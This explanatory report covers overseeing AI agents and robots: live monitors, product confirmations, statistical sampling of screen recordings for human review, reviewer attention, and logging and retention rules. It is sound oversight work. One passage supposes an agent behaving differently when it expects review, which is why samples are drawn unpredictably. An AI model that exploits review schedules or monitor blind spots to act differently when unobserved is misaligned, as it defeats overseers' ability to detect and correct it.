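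Balanced accuracy averaged 80%, both across four simulated settings and across three tasks on a real robot. The planned movement contributed to accuracy, since replacing it with one from another run of the same task lowered the second model's balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%.

The prediction added only 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the robot model took to choose its movements. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 7 millimetres in 14 milliseconds, but it would travel 7 metres in the 14 seconds that GPT-4o took to answer in Agia's tests. In the real-robot tests, the software recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the results don't show how many failures a stop would have prevented. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a car halts on a motorway.

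#### Task failure and other misbehaviour

These robot monitors detect failure at the assigned task, but a robot can complete its task and still misbehave. If a robot pushes a chair into place on time but brushes against someone's hand, the progress probe would raise no alarm, because the robot is on schedule. If an operator uses runs like this one to set the alarm threshold, the monitor will treat such contact as normal. CURA has the same problem because it learns what is normal from runs that completed their tasks, whatever else the agent did.

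Operators therefore need separate checks for harms that can occur even when the agent succeeds at its task. Some could be simple rules, such as a limit on force or a minimum distance from people. Others could use the final-state checks and system events that operators of computer-use agents already have, if the software can read them before the next action runs.

### Safeguards in products

Developers have also built live checks into their products. The system card for Operator, a browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, described a separate model that monitored the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible malicious instruction. Operator also asked the user to confirm consequential actions, such as purchases. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent later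 that year and kept the confirmations and watch mode.

The action checker that Google described in December 2025 for agents in its Chrome browser resembles DeAction. A separate model reviews each planned action, and if it rejects one, the agent has to plan again. The checker receives a description of the action but not the raw content of the web page, so malicious text on the page can't influence it directly. But the checker will also miss any warning on the page that the description leaves out.

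Confirmations and watch mode avoid much of the false-alarm problem by making a person part of the normal process. This is reasonable for one user with one agent. In the example fleet, though, watch mode would require a person for every agent working on a sensitive site. If each agent asked for two confirmations an hour, people would have to answer 16,000 a day and might soon start approving them without looking.

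## Sampling recordings for human review

Even if people can't keep up with 16,000 confirmations a day, they can still look closely at a small part of the finished work, and the operator has to decide which part. Suppose that 10 of the 480,000 one-minute stretches in the example fleet's day show misbehaviour, and that two reviewers have time to watch 600 stretches in total (ten hours). The chance that those 600 include at least one of the 10 can be about 1% or about 66%, depending on how the operator picks them.

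### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every stretch has the same chance of selection. If a share p of all stretches is bad, one random pick misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one bad stretch is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the fleet, p is one in 48,000, so 600 picks have a 1.2% chance of including a bad stretch. At ten hours of viewing a day, the reviewers would come across one about every 80 days. An even chance of finding something on a given day takes about 540 hours of viewing, or 108 reviewers at the same five hours each. (The formula gives 555 hours because it allows the same stretch to come up twice.)

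Random samples are much better at finding common faults. If agents ignored a warning in 1% of stretches, a random sample of 600 would include about six cases, and the chance of including none would be 0.2%. Auditors use the same calculation in discovery sampling. They choose an error rate they would be unwilling to overlook, then make the sample large enough that it would very likely contain at least one error at that rate.

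A sample with no bad stretches also sets an upper limit on the rate. The 95% limit is the rate p at which a sample of n stretches would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and p ≈ 3/n. For 600 clean stretches the limit is 0.5%, or 2,400 bad minutes a day across the fleet, so an operator who reports this result has ruled out only very widespread misbehaviour. If every day's sample is clean, the limit falls to about 110 bad minutes a day after 22 days. Lowering it to 10 would take 240 days, and the operator would probably have updated the agents several times by then.

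Both formulas assume that reviewers recognise every bad stretch they see. If they notice only a share r, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ and the upper limit rises to 3/(rn). With r at 40%, finding nothing bad in 600 stretches rules out only rates above 1.25%.

### Choosing the riskiest recordings

A risk score can narrow the search for rare misbehaviour. The score might come from a monitor, a judge or a simple rule, such as whether a payment form was on the screen. Suppose it places 8 of the 10 bad stretches in the top 1%, which contains 4,800 stretches. If reviewers watch a random 600 of these, they have a one-in-eight chance of watching any given bad stretch in the group. The chance of missing all eight is about (7/8)⁸, or 34%, so they have a 66% chance of seeing at least one. On average, they will see one bad stretch a day, 80 times as many as with a simple random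 sample.

People who watch many cameras already select in a similar way. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) tracked the eye movements of two operators in a Scottish police control room with about 100 camera feeds. Both operators spent more than 90% of their time on a single monitor, where they called up one feed at a time. They watched nightclubs closely at night but seldom in the middle of the morning. An earlier experiment cited in the paper may explain why they looked so little at the wall of screens. Viewers detected 83% of suspicious events in a prison when they watched 4 monitors at once and 84% with 9, but only 64% with 16.

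A written rule that selects feeds with known probabilities lets reviewers estimate how many incidents occurred from the number they find. An experienced operator's judgement may be a good guide to where trouble is likely, but it doesn't allow such an estimate, because nobody knows how likely the operator was to pick a particular feed.

### Measuring what the score misses

Reviewers who watch only the top 1% will never find the other two bad stretches. They may also mistake a drop in the score's accuracy for an improvement in the agents. If an update to the agents made misbehaviour look different, the score might place only 2 of the 10 bad stretches in the top group, and reviewers would find fewer problems even though there were just as many. To tell the difference, they also need to watch some stretches picked regardless of score, much as Anthropic's reviewers open random interactions as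 well as those a report cites.

The operator can combine the two approaches by giving every stretch some chance of selection. Each bad stretch that reviewers find then counts as 1/π, where π is its probability of selection, and the estimated total is the sum over all the finds:

estimated number of bad stretches = Σ 1/πᵢ.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because each bad stretch enters the sum with probability π and adds 1/π when it does, so it contributes 1 on average. The table applies the method to the fleet, with the two bad stretches outside the top 1% falling in different groups.

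| Risk score | Stretches | Bad stretches | Reviewed | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 4,800 | 8 | 400 | 12 |
| Next 9% | 43,200 | 1 | 150 | 288 |
| Remaining 90% | 432,000 | 1 | 50 | 8,640 |

Over many days, the weighted estimate averages 10, the true number. Without the weights, a rate estimated from the reviewers' finds would be more than 50 times too high, because most of the sample comes from the riskiest group. Covering the lower groups reduces the chance of finding something in the top group on a given day from 66% to 50%.

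An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. On nearly every day the lowest group adds nothing to the estimate, but when a reviewer does find something there, the estimate jumps by 8,640. Even after 22 days without a find in that group, the 3/n limit would still allow almost 1,200 bad stretches a day. Reviewers can therefore use a small random sample to detect that the score is failing on a large scale, but not to confirm that it misses only one or two cases. Operators can learn more by planting known cases of misbehaviour and checking how the score ranks them, which takes no viewing time. However, the planted cases may not resemble misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, so they can't replace the random sample.

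### Groups, amounts and triggers

The table is an example of stratified sampling, in which the operator divides the recordings into groups and samples each one separately. The groups can also be agents, applications or types of task. A simple random sample of 600 stretches a day leaves about 55% of the fleet's 1,000 agents unseen on a given day, while a rota that takes one stretch from each of 600 agents a day covers them all within two days. If all the agents run the same model, they probably share most of its faults, and it may be more useful to sample every type of task and every software version.

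Financial auditors often sample by amount. In monetary unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the payment that contains it. Suppose the fleet pays out $10 million a day and an auditor selects every 50,000th dollar from a random starting point. A payment of $5,000 has a 10% chance of selection, and one of $50,000 or more is certain to be selected. The auditor could then watch the recording of each selected payment. This works well for finding expensive errors, but it reveals little about harms with no dollar value, such as an agent reading private documents.

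Triggered review begins with an event, such as a monitor's alarm, a customer's complaint or a first payment to a new supplier. A complaint may also prompt a search of the screen history for related recordings. If reviewers examine every recording that sets off a trigger, each has a selection probability of 1, so each problem they find counts once in the weighted total. But triggers can overload reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats review as a limited resource that shrinks as the reviewer tires, and argues that sending too many cases to a person can make the system less safe. An operator could set a daily limit and, when alarms exceed it, review a random sample of them drawn with known probabilities.

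Selection should also be unpredictable. If an agent's behaviour depends on whether a person will review the work, a sample that the agent can anticipate will not represent the rest of its work. The operator can avoid this by drawing the sample after the work is finished, on a system the agent can't access. Random timing matters even when the agent can't anticipate review. If reviewers always watched the first minute of each hour, and the agents began each hour by checking their email, the sample would show little besides email.

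### Clips or whole episodes

Ten hours of viewing can cover 600 separate minutes or 10 complete one-hour recordings. If the 10 bad minutes are in 10 different recordings, both plans have a 1.2% chance of finding at least one. If all 10 are in one recording, viewing separate minutes still has a 1.2% chance, but viewing complete recordings has only a 0.125% chance, because that recording has to be among the 10 chosen from 8,000.

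Whole recordings also give a less precise estimate of the overall rate, because neighbouring minutes tend to be alike. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of minutes taken from each recording and ρ is the correlation between minutes of the same recording. With m at 60 and ρ at 0.1, the factor is 6.9. The 600 minutes in ten whole recordings would then be worth only about 87 separate minutes.

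A more serious weakness of short clips is that a reviewer who sees only one minute can't compare it with the user's instruction or notice misbehaviour spread over many steps. A sensible compromise is to pick minutes at random but show each one with the user's instruction and a summary of the task, and let the reviewer open the rest of the recording. This takes longer than watching the clip alone. At the rate of *AgentHorizon*'s review, about 16 hours per hour of recording, ten hours of clips would take about 160 hours to review.

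### Random review of police body cameras

Police supervisors also have far more body-camera footage than they can watch. Chicago police rules require the lieutenant in charge of each watch to review one randomly selected recording per tour of duty. In 2019 the city's inspector general found that police districts had not completed all the required reviews, that the department had no standard way of selecting recordings at random, and that it did not effectively monitor whether lieutenants followed the rule.

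Two years later, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up* (2021), the department had only partly fixed these problems. It had tested software that picked a recording for the lieutenant, but decided it was too expensive to buy. A training bulletin repeated the requirement without explaining how to make a random selection. Without that guidance, a busy lieutenant choosing by hand might prefer short or uneventful recordings, which would bias the sample.

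The department also had no procedure for finding incidents that officers should have recorded but didn't. A random sample of recordings can't include these incidents. An operator of AI agents can avoid the same gap by sampling from a list of tasks kept by a separate system and treating a missing recording as a finding. Chicago's police have a simpler check that would also suit agents. A regularly updated report shows how much footage each officer recorded, including officers who recorded none.

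The police department in South Bend, Indiana, combines random selection with a minimum for each officer. According to Police Magazine's *Indiana Agency's Policy Mandates Random Inspection of Officers' Body Camera Footage* (2019), sergeants must sample at least five videos a month from the officers they supervise and watch at least 15 minutes of each officer's footage at least three times a year. The minimum ensures that some of every officer's footage is reviewed, but 45 minutes a year is too little to reveal anything an officer does only occasionally.

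A city audit in Austin, Texas, examined 151 videos. FOX 7 Austin's *City audit shows APD supervisors are not reviewing body camera footage* reports that the lens was blocked in 4% of them and that another 4% stopped before the incident ended. If the auditors picked the videos at random, the true share for each problem could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8.5%. According to the headline, supervisors in Austin were not doing their reviews either. The experience of both cities suggests that an operator should log which recordings the system selected and which ones people reviewed.

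### What reviewers notice

People miss many errors even when they review the material. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

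The participants in the initial study ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

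The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary cited screenshots for its statements, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Errors found | Correct answers accepted | Average time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
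| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

These percentages come from only 23 judgements of wrong answers for each design, and each design had its own tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake within a step.

For the last study, the team built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, and the average times were 221 and 233 seconds, respectively.

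The published averages imply that people found 13 of 24 errors with either interface. The new interface's small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the interface showed one whenever the agent itself reported meeting the requirement.

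#### Confidence and time

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the same false confidence among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Each person completed six programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When they did not, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

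Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code. Still, time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence, so an operator could have a second person check unusually quick reviews. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

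People seem to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

#### Recognising the moment to step in

Problems can be just as hard to correct while the agent is still working. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not improve as much at correcting such actions once they were visible.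 Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that the moment needed their judgement.

Interviews suggest that people also ration their effort. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Some interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the agent's reasoning or give up on it because there is too much to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the more people rely on agents, the more they lose the skills and attention that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but their position paper does not test whether these measures work for overseeing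 agents.

### Attention over a long session

Reviewers might also miss more as a session goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the classic experiments of the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* notes that the decline typically began within 15 minutes in later laboratory studies, and after as little as 8 minutes in very demanding tasks.

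Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure of discrimination,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of targets that people report, F is the share of harmless items they wrongly report, and z converts each share into its position on a standard normal curve. A reviewer with H at 90% and F at 5% has a d′ of 2.93. If the same reviewer grows more cautious and F falls to 1%, H falls to about 73%, although d′ has not changed. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the time. An operator who sees a reviewer's flags become rarer during a shift can't tell which of these is happening without known cases to test the reviewer on.

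#### Whether the decline carries over to recordings

The largest study of real work found no such decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 specialists who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they detected stayed the same over up to 200 women in a row, which took most specialists more than two hours. They also became faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. A Norwegian study that the researchers discuss did find that detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

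The specialists could have kept a steady rate and still missed many cancers. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years, although some of these may not have been visible during screening.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from laboratory results. A mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist moves on, while a radar signal soon disappears. The specialists also chose their own pace and breaks, and they had a strong reason to care about the result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a study of airport baggage screening in which people allowed to work for up to an hour, stopping when they wanted, detected as many simulated threats as people limited to 20 minutes.

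By this reasoning, the risk for reviewers of AI agents depends on how they view the material. Someone who watches a live screen or plays a recording without pausing is much like the radar operator, while someone who pages through stored screenshots at their own speed is closer to the mammography specialist. This is a good reason to let reviewers pause, go back and choose their breaks, though evidence from medical experts may not hold for less skilled or less motivated reviewers.

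### When there is almost nothing to find

People are also more likely to miss a target if targets are rare. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Bad stretches in the fleet would be far rarer, at 0.002% of a random sample and 0.17% of the top-scoring group. A risk score makes reviewing more productive and somewhat less monotonous, but reviewers would still watch about 600 stretches for each bad one.

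An operator could make targets more common by planting cases, as airport security does with simulated threats, but the evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which the only remedy that worked was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and these also increased false alarms. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, visible failures had only a brief effect, which also suggests that an occasional planted case would do little.

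Planted cases are still the most direct way to measure what reviewers notice. Adding 30 to the daily 600 takes half an hour of viewing. If the reviewers catch 20 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 47% and 83%, and a few more days of results would narrow the range. The operator can then use this rate for r in the formulas.

Another option is to have two people check each recording, as English breast screening does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over this double check. But people tend to miss the same difficult problems, which limits how much a second reviewer helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who resolved a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. If half of all problems were as hard as the hardest task there and half as easy as the easiest, one reviewer would notice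 about 42% of them and two would notice 55%, compared with 66% if every problem were equally difficult. In the same hours, two people watching different recordings would find about 50% more problems than two watching the same one. Double review therefore makes the most sense for a recording that matters in its own right, such as one that prompted a complaint.

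## Proposals and rules for recording agents

A reviewer can return to a recording after a complaint only if someone kept it, and for most agents the operator still decides whether to keep one. Researchers have proposed standard records for robots since 2017 and for software agents since 2023, and the EU has passed logging requirements for some AI systems. Almost all of these proposals and rules suit text logs or sensor readings better than hours of video.

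### Proposals for software agents

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests giving users a ledger of the agent's actions and reasoning. A ledger slows the agent down less than requests for approval do, but the user sees each action only after it has happened. The paper therefore advises that actions recorded in the ledger without approval should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

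Users may not have time to read the ledger, so the white paper also proposed a second AI system to monitor the first. If the monitor used the same model as the agent and checked all the text the agent produced, the cost of running the agent could double. This estimate leaves out images, but a monitor for a computer-use agent would also have to read screenshots, which are about 1,550 tokens each at full size by Google's rate. Shavit and colleagues mention images mainly as a source of risk, because they can contain messages that people can't see.

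Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, considered in more detail who should hold the records and who may read them. They assessed three measures:

- **Agent identifiers** tell other parties that they are dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. A bank could receive an identifier with each payment request, along with information about the agent's user and developer.
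- **Real-time monitoring** flags or blocks problematic actions as they happen. It doesn't require anyone to store a log.
- **Activity logs** record some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the company that runs the agent and the services it uses can keep them.

A log can range from a few summaries to a detailed record of everything the agent does. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more when the risk is higher. They also note that some harms appear only after an agent has finished its work, so logs may have to outlast the agent.

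They would limit access to records by granularity and quantity. Granularity is how much detail a reader sees, from overall statistics to records that identify people. Quantity is how many records the reader can open, from all of them to a few that the reader must justify requesting. In the example fleet, a manager might see only the number of alarms per week, while an auditor investigating a supplier's complaint about a payment could open the recording of that one payment.

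The definition of an activity log is broad enough to include screenshots, since these are inputs. But the paper discusses images mainly as outputs that a watermark can label, not as inputs that agents receive for hours at a time.

Companies have since introduced measures like these, though unevenly. Several products now have confirmations and live monitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can confirm where they come from, but the signature identifies the service, not the individual user. OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, that monitor reads messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and people see only the interactions that look problematic. This is close to what Shavit and colleagues proposed, and the monitor still relies on text.

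*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, said that visibility into agents was still limited, even though developers can design them to record their own activity automatically.

### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka similarly proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to establish how and why a robot caused an accident. Larger aircraft have had such recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement.

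*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea of a robot data recorder into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. Each entry can include motor positions, sensor readings, spoken commands, camera images, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them.

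Almost all of this is optional. The draft requires only the entry's size, date and time, the robot's own clock time, and a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data. A recorder could meet the standard without storing anything the robot sensed or did. Anyone who changes an entry can also calculate a new checksum, so a hash chain would be much safer.

The draft allows imagery only as still pictures. It suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds or less often. By the capture formula, a hand that comes within a robot arm's reach for 2 seconds would appear in an image only 20% of the time. A 5-millisecond knock would have a 0.25% chance of appearing in the sensor readings. These settings may suit a slow robot that talks with visitors, but they would miss much of what matters around a fast-moving arm.

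The stills save less space than one might expect. The draft's example image takes up 307,200 bytes, so saving one every 10 seconds uses at least 110 megabytes an hour. Continuous video would use less than four times as much, based on Microsoft's figure for a recorded meeting. A robot with a modern video encoder might make better use of the same memory by recording low-quality video.

The recorder is a ring buffer, a fixed-size store that overwrites its oldest entry when full, so it always holds the most recent activity. With 32 gigabytes of memory and only the example images, it would hold about 290 hours of activity, or 36 eight-hour days. If investigators need an older entry, a newer one will already have replaced it.

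*The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, from the Oxford-based Responsible Technology Institute, describes a presentation of the standard to a group of British parliamentarians. The closest legal equivalent is probably in the EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027. It requires makers of machines whose control software can change its own behaviour to ensure that data on safety-related decisions can be recorded and kept for a year. It does not specifically require camera images.

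### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act imposes broader logging duties, but only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). An agent that pays a firm's invoices would probably fit neither category, but it might become subject to the duties if the firm also used it to rank job candidates.

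The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main requirement, that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the retention rule for providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market. Providers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

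Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's control. Other laws, especially data protection law, can override the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

None of the three articles expressly requires a company to store video or screenshots. The closest requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising faces. Their logs must include the input data that led to each match, which for a camera would usually be the image. The logs do not have to include the image when the system misses a match, so an investigator could check false matches more easily than missed ones.

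Article 12 does not seem to require computer-use agents to record their screen input, because the legislators mentioned input data explicitly for remote identification and could have done the same for other systems. The argument for requiring it is that the article calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a click is hard to trace without the screen the agent was responding to. Regulators and courts have yet to settle how the article applies to these agents.

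The two readings lead to very different storage costs. Six months of action logs from the example fleet would take up less than 2 terabytes and cost under $40 a month to store. Six months of video would take up 576 terabytes and cost about $3,300 to $12,100 a month.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) identifies a different weakness in current logs, which typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that these records are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because serious failures often happen when people are confused about who is responsible for what or when nobody exercises oversight. On this view, a log should show whether a person reviewed a payment as well as which button the agent clicked to make it.

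#### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

The duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The legislators attributed the change to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

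Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt, as are later units of the same type and model, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For agents, the exemption's effect will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, frequent updates would soon bring most agents under the rules. Otherwise, a company could release an agent in November 2027 and improve it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

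The amendment moves machinery, including industrial robots, out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect Article 12 and the retention duty for providers in Article 19. But the amendment does not list Article 26, so a factory that uses a robot may have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs.

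### What cars record

Rules for cars are the most developed precedent. UN Regulation No. 160 sets requirements for event data recorders, which store measurements such as speed, braking and steering around a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a second record of when the system was driving, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver did so. Neither regulation requires the car to store video. The second record helps answer the question of responsibility that the *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper raises. An operator of computer-use agents could likewise log each time a user approves an action or takes back control.

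An event data recorder uses a ring buffer with a trigger. It keeps overwriting the last few seconds of measurements until something suggests a crash, such as an airbag going off or the car's speed changing by more than 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. It then saves the measurements from about 5 seconds before the crash and from the crash itself. The record of who was driving also overwrites its oldest entries when full, but it stores only short entries, so it can cover a much longer period.

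This design saves a lot of memory, but an event that doesn't set off a trigger is soon lost. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian and carries them along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by only 30 × 80/1,580, or about 1.5 kilometres an hour. This change is far below the threshold, and a near miss changes the speed even less. The recorder will therefore save the collision only if the impact sets off another trigger, such as a pop-up bonnet.

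Computer-use agents have no obvious equivalent of a crash. When the accounting agent clicks past the warning about changed bank details, the software continues normally, and the first sign of trouble may be a complaint weeks later. The length of the buffer therefore matters as much as the trigger. If a share q of harmful events sets off a trigger, T is the delay before someone asks for the recording of any other event, and B is the length of the buffer, the share of events still available in full is

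q + (1 − q) × P(T ≤ B).

The table shows the result for the example fleet if 60% of harmful events set off a trigger and someone discovers the others after an average of 60 days. It assumes the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are more common than long ones.

| Length of the buffer | Harmful events available in full | Video stored | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
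| 5 seconds | 60% | Under 1 GB | Negligible |
| 7 days | 64% | 22 TB | $130 to $470 |
| 30 days | 76% | 96 TB | $550 to $2,000 |
| 180 days | 98% | 576 TB | $3,300 to $12,100 |

The percentages depend entirely on the assumed delays. A firm that reconciles its accounts weekly would find most payment errors within 7 days, so a longer buffer would help little with those errors.

Triggers for saving video can also be much more sensitive than alarms that call a person. A false alarm might take a reviewer five minutes, while keeping an extra hour of video for a year costs at most about 10 cents. An operator could save the recording whenever an agent makes a payment, changes a setting or opens an unfamiliar application. If 10% of the fleet's recordings were saved this way, a year of saved video would take up about 117 terabytes and cost roughly $670 to $2,500 a month to store.

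### Keeping different records for different periods

The car's two recorders suggest a general approach, in which the operator keeps bulky records briefly and compact ones for much longer. Applied to the example fleet, it could look like this:

| Record | Kept for | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compressed video | 30 days, or longer after a trigger | 96 TB, plus saved recordings | $550 to $2,000, plus saved recordings |
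| One screenshot a minute, plus 20 frames an hour that summaries cite | 1 year | 47 TB | $270 to $980 |
| Action log | Permanently | 2 to 4 TB for each year of work | $12 to $77 for each year kept |

The action log and the cited frames should be enough for the auditor looking into the missing January payment, even after the full video is gone. The one-a-minute screenshots would probably add little to that investigation, but they could help answer a question nobody anticipated, such as which applications the agent had open that afternoon.

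The scheme is weaker for brief physical events. The longer record keeps only one frame a minute, so a hand within a robot arm's reach for 2 seconds has about a 3% chance of appearing in it. After 30 days, the evidence would almost certainly be gone unless a trigger had saved it. A robot operator should therefore use a distance sensor as a trigger, or keep the full video longer and the sparse images for less time.

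Operators also need to extend the deletion deadline when they learn of a problem. If a complaint arrives on day 29, the system should keep the relevant video while someone investigates. Car recorders similarly prevent later events from overwriting the data from a crash in which the airbags went off.

### The case against keeping more

Storage is cheap, and the main objections to keeping every recording are about privacy. Screen and camera recordings capture people who never agreed to be recorded. An agent that answers a firm's email records what customers wrote, and a household robot records visitors and children. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more activities, information about an agent may reveal as much as information about its user. A company or government could use the records for surveillance, and since many agents run through a few companies, agents' activity may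 be easier to monitor than people's own.

Monitoring may also lead users to censor themselves, even when it is meant to benefit them, as Shavit and colleagues note. For example, someone might avoid asking an agent about an illness if an employer could later watch the recording.

The recordings could also be stolen. The fleet's 30-day archive would contain 240,000 hours of screens, including bank details, contracts and private messages. Even the small action log can be dangerous, because a log of every key press includes any password the agent types. Encryption helps, and so does masking passwords and faces before storage. But masking also loses information, and software that hides all account numbers would remove what the auditor in the payment example needs.

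A permanent action log may also conflict with data protection law, which in the EU generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The operator might have to delete entries after a fixed period, or remove names and typed text from older ones.

#### Retention by providers

Some business customers do not want their AI provider to keep any data. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that providers offered contracts with no logging of inputs or outputs, the option to delete logs after a set time, and guarantees that data would stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Some of these contracts still allowed real-time monitoring for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Under the delays assumed above, only about 5% of the events that set off no trigger would be discovered within that time.

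Consumer products can keep data for longer. According to OpenAI's help pages in early 2025, the company could keep deleted Operator chats and their screenshots for up to 90 days. That was a maximum, whereas an investigator needs a guaranteed minimum. Retention terms vary by product and contract, so a firm should check the current terms before relying on a provider's copy as evidence.

A no-retention contract can still allow good oversight if the customer keeps its own recordings. The provider then never holds a large archive of other companies' screens, and the customer decides who may view its recordings. But the customer has to arrange this deliberately. The AI Act's retention duties cover only logs under a company's control, so a provider that keeps no logs and a customer that never receives any may both have nothing to retain.
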